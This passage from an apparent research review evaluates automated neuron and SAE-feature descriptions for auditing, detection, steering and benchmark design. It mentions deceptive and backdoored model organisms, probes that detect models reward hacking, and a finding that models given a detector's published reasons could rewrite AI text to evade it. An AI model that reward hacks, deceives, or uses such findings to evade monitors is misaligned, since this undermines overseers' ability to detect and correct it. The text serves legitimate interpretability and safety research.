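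Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. For models distilled from those trained on pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. This may be because artificial training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools pick up. A distilled model learns only from another model's ordinary-looking answers, so it may not acquire the same traces.

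The main results don't cover descriptions of units. The team tried SAEs but got little valid signal from them and left them out of the comparison. The models are also tiny by current standards, and liking Italian food is very different from deception. Even so, the study gives good reason not to choose between description methods based on one model organism, because their ranking might change with another training method. AuditBench also supports this caution, since its agent's success rate, averaged across tools, ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of four types of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

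*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour may also make a model less coherent and less capable in unrelated ways, in which case a tool might detect the damage instead of the behaviour. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project that built a collection of deceptive models to test whether tools that examine a model's internals could detect the deception. The project began with much the same complaint that critics make about neuron descriptions. Its organizer concluded that the models were too artificial for the results to apply to the most capable systems.

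If most model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret, the successes of NLAs and activation oracles probably overstate how well they would work on a real hidden behaviour. The weak results for SAE features would then be stronger evidence against them, since the features failed under favourable conditions. But model organisms may also understate how well SAEs work. An SAE trained on general text has never encountered a fake Oxford paper, whereas a natural fault may involve familiar concepts, such as flattery, for which it already has features. Audits of ordinary models could settle this, but nobody knows how many faults such an audit has missed, so researchers can't calculate a success rate.

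## Can descriptions pick out units that detect or steer behaviour, and do simpler tools do it better?

Once developers know what a model does wrong, they may want to detect that behaviour in everyday use or suppress it. A list of descriptions offers a quick way to do both without collecting labelled examples or training anything. The user searches the list for a concept, such as making weapons, then either uses the matching unit's activation as a detector or adjusts it to steer the model. In the tests so far, neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a text search did, but usually less well than a trained classifier. SAE features chosen by description did poorly at both detection and steering, and prompting was the best way to steer.

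### How one neuron can do both jobs

A neuron always adds the same vector **w**ᵢ to the model's internal state, multiplied by its activation *a*ᵢ(*x*) on input *x*. Shone and Dunlap therefore think of it as a steering vector that the model itself switches on in certain contexts.

To use the neuron as a detector, the user ignores **w**ᵢ and flags a text when *a*ᵢ(*x*) passes some threshold. To steer, the user ignores *a*ᵢ(*x*) and adds the vector whatever the input is:

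new state = old state + *α***w**ᵢ

where *α* is the strength. A description based on exemplars can therefore be enough for detection, while steering depends on the neuron's effect on the output, which such a description can miss.

### The Anthropic Fellows' tests

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested both detection and steering on models with public weights. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using their exemplars, their descriptions and the J-lens, a readout of what a neuron's vector contributes to the output.

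The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, the obvious alternatives for someone without labelled data, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so the exact layer where a user adds a steering vector may not matter much.

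The agent could see the exemplars, so the descriptions may have added little. The J-lens readout does add information, and it is probably the most useful of the three sources for steering because it directly concerns the output.

The descriptions may have been most useful as a search index. A computer can quickly compare a query with every description, whereas it is impractical for an agent to read the top passages for hundreds of thousands of neurons. If search was their main use, a rough description that puts the right neuron on a shortlist would be nearly as good as a precise one. A similarity search over the passages themselves would test whether producing the shortlist requires descriptions.

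The steering result also needs a standard of comparison. "Trained methods" vary enormously in how well they steer, as an earlier benchmark had shown.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several simple methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was the Neuronpedia description of an SAE feature, and the benchmark tested that feature against the other methods. AxBench is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a feature does what its description suggests.

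The training set for each concept had 144 examples, made up of responses that a language model wrote to include the concept, paired with responses that didn't include it. The detection test used about 72 other examples, some deliberately difficult. For a concept like "river banks", one of these might be a text about financial banks. Detection scores are AUCs.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary requests while each method tried to work the concept into the answer. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (*c*), for relevance to the request (*r*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

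score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the request therefore gets nothing. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for each concept on five requests, and measured performance on five others.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
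| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, averages the model's activations over examples with the concept, subtracts the average over examples without it, and uses the difference to detect the concept and steer the model.

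The last two rows are the most informative about descriptions, because both use the same SAE and differ only in how the team picked the feature. Picking it with the 144 labelled examples instead of by its description closed about 90% of the gap in detection between the feature picked by description and the best method. So in most cases the SAE contained a good detector, but it wasn't the feature whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They suggest that better descriptions, such as those by Choi and colleagues, might improve the result.

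Better descriptions of this kind might not help with steering. The features chosen with labels were much better detectors than the described ones, but steered slightly worse. The contrast was starker for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score and one of the lowest steering scores.

The detection scores may be inflated. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical quirks of text written by language models. Real harmful text may be harder to recognize from its vocabulary. But these quirks should have made the task easier for the SAE features too, especially if their descriptions were mostly about particular tokens.

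Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and the margin was larger on the larger model. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the team put it before the request. Like a search of the descriptions, this needs only the concept in words as input, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Steering the internals more strongly always made the answers less relevant to the request. A developer might still prefer that kind of steering where users have an incentive to jailbreak a prompt, but AxBench used only ordinary requests.

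### What later work changed

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They found that SAE features could steer nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench if a supervised procedure both selected and labelled the features. They also report that the interpretability-based parts of their procedure alone could select features with a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. Finally, they found that good steering may not require an SAE with very few active features, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had reported.

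This changes the conclusion about SAEs more than the conclusion about descriptions. Wu and colleagues had underestimated how well the features could steer, but a user who needs supervision to find the right features loses the main advantage of searching a list. LoRA also scored well below prompting in the original results.

Some examples in the Transformer Circuits Thread show why a search can fail even when the descriptions look right. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed from their standard summaries to be about blue, but one had neither exemplars nor later effects that were specific to blue. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features whose summaries looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they multiplied its activation by a negative number, so a user who picked at random from a group of four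 would be wrong three times out of four. The researchers chose the groups for having this property, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### Probes as the simple alternative

A user with labelled examples can train a probe directly on the model's activations and skip the descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that classifiers built on SAE features do about as well as ordinary linear probes but no better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and found SAE features little help in probes. These probes learn from labels which features to use, so the results concern the features themselves, not the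 quality of their descriptions.

Ordinary probes can detect harmful prompts with very little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. One kind of probe was about as good as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and it added almost no computation because it reused activations the model had already produced. When the probe screened prompts first and passed only the suspicious ones to a large classifier, computation fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

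The details matter for anyone who wants to use a single neuron in the same way. A probe, like a neuron, gives a score at every token, and the user has to turn these into one verdict. Averaging works badly on long prompts, because a short dangerous passage disappears among harmless tokens. The better probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens:

*m*ₜ = 0.5 × *s*ₜ + 0.5 × *m*ₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the score at token *t*, and takes the highest value that *m*ₜ reaches. Suppose that 10 tokens in a row score 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.01, but the running average peaks at 0.999. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe based on plain averages did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. They warn that they didn't test any of these detectors against attackers who were trying to fool them in particular.

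Another simple option is to ask the model directly, which, like searching the descriptions, requires no labels. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) finds that asking without giving examples is a reasonable baseline when enough compute is available. Probes can do substantially better with enough training data. The paper also combines the two methods by describing the monitoring task in a prompt and then training a probe on the activations that follow.

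### When a worse detector may be the better choice

The usual argument for described units, that labels may not exist, is weaker now that language models can write labelled examples. In AxBench, each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 of them would cost less than one cent. Cunningham and colleagues' 70,000 prompts were also synthetic, written by Claude models from a document that set out which content to allow and which to restrict. Someone who can describe a concept well enough to search for it can usually have a model write examples of it, and a probe trained on those examples will probably detect the concept better than a described unit.

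Described neurons still have an advantage if the user wants to try hundreds of concepts quickly, or if written examples wouldn't resemble real cases. The second problem could arise with behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitoring such behaviour, partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Stories about cheating are easy to generate, but a probe trained on them might detect the topic and miss a model that is cheating without mentioning it. A neuron described as responding to "cheating" could have the same fault if its exemplars are also stories. Developers can train probes on real cases where they can collect them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models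 cheat to get a high reward, and probes that detect it.

The case for descriptions is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for, since a probe has to be trained to find something specific. Dugan and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues, who used SAE features to suggest what distinguishes one class of text from another. They found, for example, that a feature for mentions of being surprised or shocked predicted how much readers engaged with news, and that one for food safety problems predicted low restaurant ratings. The descriptions are the result here, since without them the researchers would have had only a feature number and a correlation.

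Shone and Dunlap's work on "unlearning" is similar. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and researchers usually judge them by whether the model now fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of public models before and after such training, using a test of knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something like a backdoor. Even an accurate detector for cyberattack questions couldn't have shown this. As in their other tests, though, they had the neurons' exemplars and output readouts as well as the descriptions.

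Finally, some people need to know why a model made a decision, as well as what it decided. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and who gets little help from a map of which pixels mattered. The best test of this case so far comes from software for detecting AI-written text.

### A detector that gives its reasons

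Schools, publishers and conferences use AI-text detectors to make accusations, and the accused usually can't find out why a detector flagged them. Dugan and colleagues set out to build a detector whose reasons people can read. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Gemma-2-2B to tell AI text from human text.
2. Train SAEs on its activations at four layers.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from 10 documents, and test the description on 50 others. The tester reads only the description and predicts how strongly each document activates the feature. Discard the feature if the rank correlation between the predictions and the true activations is below 0.7.
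4. Train a simple classifier on the features that are left. It adds up a weighted score for each, so the features that contributed most to a verdict, with their descriptions, are the explanation.

They also tried two versions that skip the first step and use SAEs of the original Gemma-2-2B, one with ready-made SAEs and the other with SAEs trained further on the kinds of text in the task. The comparisons were the fine-tuned network and gram2vec, a readable detector that uses more than 930 features such as punctuation and parts of speech.

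The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts. The training data came from a collection called COLING, whose final test set contains kinds of text that are not in the training data. RAID is a separate benchmark.

| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test | RAID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned network | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
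| gram2vec | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| SAEs of the fine-tuned network, all features | 98.1 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| The same, well-described features only | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Ready-made SAEs, all features | 84.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| The same, well-described features only | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Further-trained SAEs, all features | 86.8 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| The same, well-described features only | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |

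On unfamiliar texts, the best readable detector was also much more accurate than the network, so a user could get reasons without giving up accuracy. Requiring good descriptions barely hurt the further-trained SAEs on unfamiliar texts, but lowered the ready-made ones' score on the COLING test by 20 points.

The descriptions can't explain the gain in accuracy, since the versions without the filter did about as well or better. The SAEs may not explain it either. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2-2B had already learned to represent AI-written text during its original training, in a form that a simple classifier can use. If so, a linear probe on the same activations might have generalized just as well, which would fit Kantamneni and colleagues' results, but Dugan and colleagues didn't include one in their comparisons.

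The team also tested whether the stated reasons were the real ones. They gave a language model the description of one feature and had it rewrite a document to remove only that feature. If the description is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed to it. The rank correlation between the change in score and the feature's contribution was between 0.69 and 0.81 on academic peer reviews, and between 0.36 and 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts. Keeping only the well-described features raised the correlation in all six comparisons.

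This is one of the few experiments in which the wording of the description clearly affected the result, because the rewriter had nothing else to indicate what to remove. It also shows that a description can be an unreliable explanation for the score, since with ready-made SAEs and COLING texts, the score moved in the expected direction for only about 60% of the well-described features.

In a second test, the language model was given the full list of features behind a verdict and rewrote the document to remove them. After three rounds, between 60% and 100% of AI texts passed as human. When the model was only asked to make the text sound more human, at most 8.7% did. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists are fairly complete. The result also means that a detector that publishes its reasons shows people how to evade it.

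### What the reasons revealed about peer reviews

All the detectors that the team trained on peer reviews were almost perfect, so they suspected that something in the data made the task too easy. The descriptions of the most influential features supported this suspicion. One feature was for double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another was for an opening square bracket, which appeared in 22,541 reviews by a Llama model and 7 by people. A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop was strong evidence of a human author.

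An auditor who reads this list can see that the detector depends heavily on formatting, so it might wrongly flag an honest reviewer with unusual habits or miss a newer model with different ones. The fine-tuned network's near-perfect score does not reveal either problem. Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing all features based on formatting. Dugan and colleagues would let the detector's provider decide case by case, since a quirk that a model shows everywhere may be fair evidence.

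On COLING, the descriptions revealed a weakness that the accuracy figures did not show. The detector with ready-made SAEs did well on unfamiliar texts, but its top features included HTML code and standard software-licence wording, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it.

For the peer reviews, however, gram2vec was a simpler way to get readable reasons. It caught at least 99.7% of the AI reviews with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its features are readable without automated descriptions. The described features had a clear advantage only on the varied texts, where gram2vec did badly.

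A readable description can also be too broad. In an informal check, the team had language models turn some of the descriptions into exact search patterns and compared these with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect. The others tended to cover everything that activated the feature and other things as well, which the filter can't catch if the documents contain no counterexamples. A description that is too broad can mislead someone who wants to contest a verdict. For example, one influential feature supposedly responds to the word "potential", so a reviewer accused on that basis could point to the word in reviews they wrote years before language models existed. But if the feature responds only to a phrase like "potential limitations", showing that they used the word "potential" would not rebut the evidence against them.

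## How should competing description methods be compared on practical tasks?

In a fair comparison of description methods, only the descriptions differ. Almost none of the experiments so far meet this standard. Dugan and colleagues' rewriting test depended on the wording of the descriptions, but it used only one description method. Oikarinen and colleagues' 2026 task compared four methods, but it was much like scoring the descriptions for accuracy. Most other experiments either compared having descriptions with having none, or gave the user exemplars along with the descriptions.

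A hypothetical test can show what a fair comparison requires. A team trains an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs where the background usually indicates the type of bird. Methods A and B each describe the same 1,000 neurons. The team gives one set of descriptions to a language model and tells it only that the classifier should recognize types of bird. The language model picks the 20 neurons that seem least relevant. The team ablates them and measures the classifier's worst-group accuracy.

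### What to keep the same

Both methods have to describe the same units in the same model. Wang and colleagues' steering experiment didn't meet this requirement because it varied the SAEs instead of the descriptions.

The methods also need equal budgets, which should cover rejected candidates and any experiments as well as the final descriptions. Otherwise, if an agent like MAIA beats CLIP-Dissect, the only reason may be that it used more compute. The team could repeat the test at two or three budgets, because the best method for $10 may not be the best for $1,000.

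The test must also use the same rule for every description method to turn a text into an action. The rule must be sensitive to detail, which rules out a keyword search. The reader that applies it shouldn't see a neuron's exemplars, activations or layer, because then its choices might not depend on the text. The team should fix the reader's instructions and the number of ablations before seeing any results, then repeat the test with a different reader in case the first one favours long descriptions or a particular style.

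### Which controls are needed?

The table gives invented results for the two methods and for six controls. Without any repair, the classifier's worst-group accuracy is 60%.

| Basis for the repair | Worst-group accuracy | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 60% | Whether ablating any 20 neurons helps |
| Descriptions shuffled within each layer | 62% | Whether the choice of layers explains the gain |
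| Importance alone | 65% | Whether the neurons' influence is enough to choose them |
| Exemplars with no text | 71% | Whether the reader needs the text |
| Method B | 70% | |
| Method A | 72% | |
| Oracle that knows the right neurons | 80% | How much any choice of 20 neurons could achieve |
| Best method without descriptions | 88% | Whether descriptions are worth using for this job |

Random neurons and shuffled descriptions can be the same control. If the reader's choice depends only on the text, shuffling the descriptions across the whole network makes the choice of neurons random. Swapping descriptions only between neurons in the same layer is more informative, because the reader then picks as many neurons from each layer as before, but the wrong ones. In the example, picking neurons this way accounts for 2 of the 12 points that method A gains. The same control would have made Hernandez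 and colleagues' experiment on descriptions with many adjectives easier to interpret.

To choose neurons by importance alone, the team ranks them by their measured effect on the classifier and ignores the descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues did this in the control for their text-repair experiment.

In the exemplar control, the reader gets the images that activate each neuron most, but no description. In the example, it does nearly as well with these images as with method A's descriptions, so the descriptions add little to the images they summarize. They might still save money, because without them the reader has to process 15,000 images (15 per neuron) instead of 1,000 short texts.

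The oracle uses background labels to find the neurons whose removal helps most, using different images from those in the final test. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a small gain reflects poor descriptions or the limits of ablation. The oracle is only approximate, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000, which is too many to test. A description method might therefore beat it, as SHIFT beat its supposed upper limit on worst-group accuracy.

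Counting how many of the oracle's neurons each method finds would also be a poor way to score the methods. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined claims that a small set of neurons detects and causes a language model's false statements. Their proposed checks include reselecting the neurons on resampled data and comparing the effects of interventions on them with baselines. They found that a few neurons can predict the behaviour well without being the only set that does. A method that picks different neurons from the oracle may therefore have found an equally good repair.

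Comparing description methods A and B with the best method that doesn't use descriptions, perhaps last-layer retraining, shows how much it matters which of the two is better, although it doesn't change the answer. Orgad and colleagues' checklist includes a similar comparison. Last-layer retraining requires balanced images, so whitening is a fairer comparison if nobody has them.

### Dead salmon and random networks

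Random controls are necessary even when a repair has obviously worked, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

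In one of the paper's experiments, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes' accuracy therefore wasn't good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

Descriptions can also score well on features that have little to do with what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then tested the descriptions for accuracy. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.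 Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe accurately but unlikely to explain anything a model has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that this problem extends to a test of intervention. They fixed parts of SAEs at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of whether changing features could edit specific facts, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Success on this test is therefore not enough to conclude that an SAE has found meaningful features, though the result doesn't show that completely random features are useful, because the other parts could adapt during training.

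A completely random bird classifier would be a poor control for the repair, because it has no accuracy to improve. Shuffled descriptions are better, and the team can use them in the significance test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends:

*p* = (1 + the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real descriptions) / (1 + the number of shuffles)

If none of 20 shuffles reaches method A's result, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test takes little compute because each shuffle needs a new ablation but no new descriptions. It tests whether A's descriptions contain useful information about their neurons, but not whether they are better than B's.

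### How many runs does it take to separate two methods?

A convenient summary of the results is the share of the possible gain that a method recovers:

share = (method − shuffled) / (oracle − shuffled)

This resembles the spurious-correlation-removal measure, but its baseline is shuffled descriptions instead of the unrepaired model. Method A recovers (72 − 62) / (80 − 62), or 56%, and method B recovers 44%. The methods differ by only 2 points of accuracy, but these percentages make A look like the clear winner.

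Suppose the team retrains the classifier and reruns each method with different random seeds, and the results have a standard deviation of 3 points. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.9 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. The data are compatible with B being better. Even if A really is 2 points better, an experiment of this size has only about a 15% chance of detecting it.

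The usual target is an 80% chance, or 80% power, at the 5% significance level. The number of seeds this takes for each method is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 36

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, 3 is the standard deviation and 2 is the difference to detect. The team would have to train 72 classifiers and describe 72,000 neurons. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid, the descriptions alone would cost about $3,300.

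The team would need fewer classifiers if it ran both methods on the same ones. Some classifiers are easier to repair than others, whichever method describes them, and pairing the results removes much of this variation. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.8 across seeds, about 10 classifiers are enough to detect a 2-point difference. The team could also decide in advance that a 2-point difference is too small to matter. Detecting a 5-point difference would take only about seven seeds per method, even without pairing.

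This problem affects existing benchmarks. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and found that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation before the difference is reliable. For the bird classifier, that would be almost 12 points. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE with three seeds each. On several measures, a different kind scored best with each seed.

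### Can the task detect a bad description?

Before comparing methods, the team should check that making descriptions worse changes the result. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies two similar checks to accuracy scores. Both start with a correct description and the inputs it fits. The "missing labels" test removes half of those inputs at random, as if the description were too narrow. The "extra labels" test adds random inputs until the set has doubled, as if the description were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

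The table shows how often some common scores fell, averaged over experiments on vision and language models. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, including in a theoretical version with ideal neurons.

| Score | Description too narrow | Description too broad | Passed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
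| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including cosine similarity, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because neurons tend to respond to rare things. If a description fits only 1 input in 1,000, doubling that to 2 barely changes a score that depends mostly on the other 998. Bills and colleagues' scoring method failed because half of its texts were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. Passing doesn't prove that a score is good, but a score that fails shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a description method.

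The team can adapt both tests to a practical task. It could have a language model make each description too broad ("animals" for "grass near animals") or too narrow, then repeat the repair. It could also shuffle a quarter of the descriptions, then half, then three-quarters. If worst-group accuracy stays at 72% until half the descriptions are wrong, the task probably can't tell apart two reasonably good methods, however many seeds the team runs.

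### What can synthetic tests add?

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they specified. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of characters. Others imitate neurons, using a language model that returns a high number for words related to a concept such as road transport. To score a description, another language model reads it and picks which of three examples fits, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

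*FIND* helps explain why one method beats another. When GPT-4 described the imitation neurons from exemplars alone, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.56 when it had to choose its own test words. It often started with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron for spiders. Combining exemplars and experiments gave no improvement over exemplars alone on these neurons. But on functions that map, say, countries to their capitals, sometimes with exceptions, the combination scored 0.92, compared with 0.74 for exemplars and 0.78 for experiments. A developer could use these results to decide when experiments are worth running.

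These functions are easier to describe than many real neurons because each was built from a rule that fits in a sentence. Schwettmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring is lenient toward descriptions that are slightly wrong or too general. The functions aren't part of a model that performs a task, so the benchmark can't show whether a description would help anyone repair such a model.

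*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests descriptions of real neurons with synthetic images. An image generator makes pictures of what the description mentions, and the score depends on how much more strongly the neuron responds to these than to ordinary photographs. As a check, the paper scores correct and random labels for neurons in classifiers' final layers, where the correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones had about 0.5 or slightly less.

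The benchmark was then used to compare methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT had an AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT may have an unfair advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect came first on the benchmark's other score, the difference in average activation.

*CoSy* can't reliably detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs but is described as "black dogs", every generated image will show a black dog and activate the neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the scores that *CoSy* uses failed the missing labels test for this reason. For the bird classifier, "ducks on ponds" could score well on *CoSy* even if the neuron responds to any water, and the reader might keep the neuron because the description mentions a bird.

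A low score doesn't rule out a practical use either. MILAN did little better than chance on *CoSy*, partly because descriptions such as "white areas" are hard to turn into images. But Hernandez and colleagues used its descriptions to find neurons that respond to text and to make a classifier more robust. The two studies used different networks and layers, so their results don't contradict each other. MILAN may describe most neurons badly but still identify the ones that respond to text.

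Synthetic tests would be most informative as part of a practical task. Feldhus and Kopf recommend a benchmark of units with agreed "gold" descriptions. A team could build a classifier from artificial neurons, some responding to birds and others to backgrounds, and give the reader the correct descriptions. Suppose the oracle reaches 80% and method A reaches 72%. If the reader reaches 78% with the correct descriptions, most of A's shortfall comes from its descriptions. If the reader reaches only 73%, better descriptions would hardly help, and the team should improve the reader or the rule for choosing neurons.

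### Which practical task should come first?

The table compares the five main uses of descriptions as tests of competing methods.

| Use | Is the truth known? | Are descriptions necessary? | Does it separate methods? | How realistic is it? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing spurious features | Yes, if researchers plant the feature | Not if the user can name the feature | Probably, if the reader's choices depend on details | Moderately; planted features are often simple | Low |
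| Debugging | Yes for planted faults, seldom for real ones | Unclear; exemplars or behavioural tests may be enough | Unknown | Very, with practitioners and real errors | High |
| Auditing | Only in model organisms | Possibly, as the auditor has no starting point | Poorly so far; the auditor's skill and the planting method matter a lot | Not very, with model organisms | High |
| Detection | Yes, from labelled examples | No; a probe usually does better | Yes, but much as an accuracy score does | Very, with real cases | Low |
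| Steering | Partly; a judge rates the output | No; prompting does better | Mainly by how well they describe outputs | Moderately | Medium |

These comparisons are expensive because they need many trials. Suppose 40% of practitioners find a fault using method B's descriptions and 60% find it using A's. An experiment with 80% power to detect this difference needs about 97 people in each group. AuditBench used AI agents instead of people, but still ran 896 audits for each tool.

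Methods should be compared first on removing spurious features, as long as the reader doesn't know what the feature is. This is the only use in the table that is easy to repeat, has a known answer, and could depend on details that accuracy scores miss. Detection is just as easy to repeat, but it would mostly measure what accuracy scores already do. The test should include several kinds of planted feature, such as backgrounds, colours and written words, and some classifiers with no planted feature, to show how often a method leads the reader to damage a classifier that needed no fix.

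Debugging should come second, with the two or three methods that did best and a control group that sees only exemplars. Auditing could follow once researchers have more realistic model organisms. Steering is a lower priority because prompting is a strong alternative, though steering would be a good test for descriptions of how a unit affects the output.

A serious objection to this order is that it starts with a task that is easy to measure, removing spurious features, which simpler methods already do well. Descriptions seem more likely to be valuable in audits, where nobody knows what to look for. The two tasks may also need different things from a description. A method can help a reader sort neurons into "bird" and "background" without ever producing the phrase that would make an auditor suspect a hidden motive. If researchers dropped every method that did badly on bird photographs, they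 might drop the best one for auditing language models.

Despite this argument for starting with audits and accepting less certain results, it makes more sense to run the less resource-intensive task first. An audit that fails to separate two methods is hard to interpret, because the descriptions, the agent or the model organism could be responsible. The first task can reveal faults in the experiment itself, such as a reader that ignores details. Only methods that do no better than shuffled descriptions should be dropped at this stage, and even those deserve a small trial in an audit if they were designed for language models.

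### How to stop methods from being tuned to the benchmark

Once a benchmark matters, developers will improve their scores on it, whether or not their descriptions become more useful. Luck alone can produce a misleading winner. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a method on the bird classifier, runs each with five seeds and reports the best version. On average, the reported score will be about 2.5 points above the true value, which is more than the difference between A and B. The developer should therefore choose a version on one set of tasks and report its results on another.

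A method can also resemble the test so closely that a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy. INVERT's use of AUC is one example. Another is *LINE* (2026), a description method that generates images of concepts similarly to *CoSy*. Generating images may be a good way to find accurate descriptions, but the evidence of their accuracy should then come from real photographs. More generally, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using separate data to write descriptions and to test them.

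Keeping the test tasks secret is the best protection against developers tuning their methods to them. Organizers could publish a few classifiers with known faults for development, then run each submitted method on classifiers its developers have never seen. The hidden set should include kinds of fault that are absent from the public one. Otherwise, developers could train their methods to mention the public kinds, such as reliance on backgrounds or colours. Each method should write its descriptions before the organizers reveal the classifier's task, since a real database of descriptions has to serve users whose problems nobody anticipated.

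The organizers should also enter a program that never reads the descriptions. Chen found that simple rules of this kind could beat language models on existing accuracy tests. If such a program does well at the repair, the benchmark has a loophole. A loophole in one task matters less when the benchmark has many different tasks. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit used 113 datasets, while an older version of the same test used five. Running that many hidden tasks would be expensive, and the organizers would have to replace them from time to time, because developers learn a little from each published ranking about what the hidden tasks reward.
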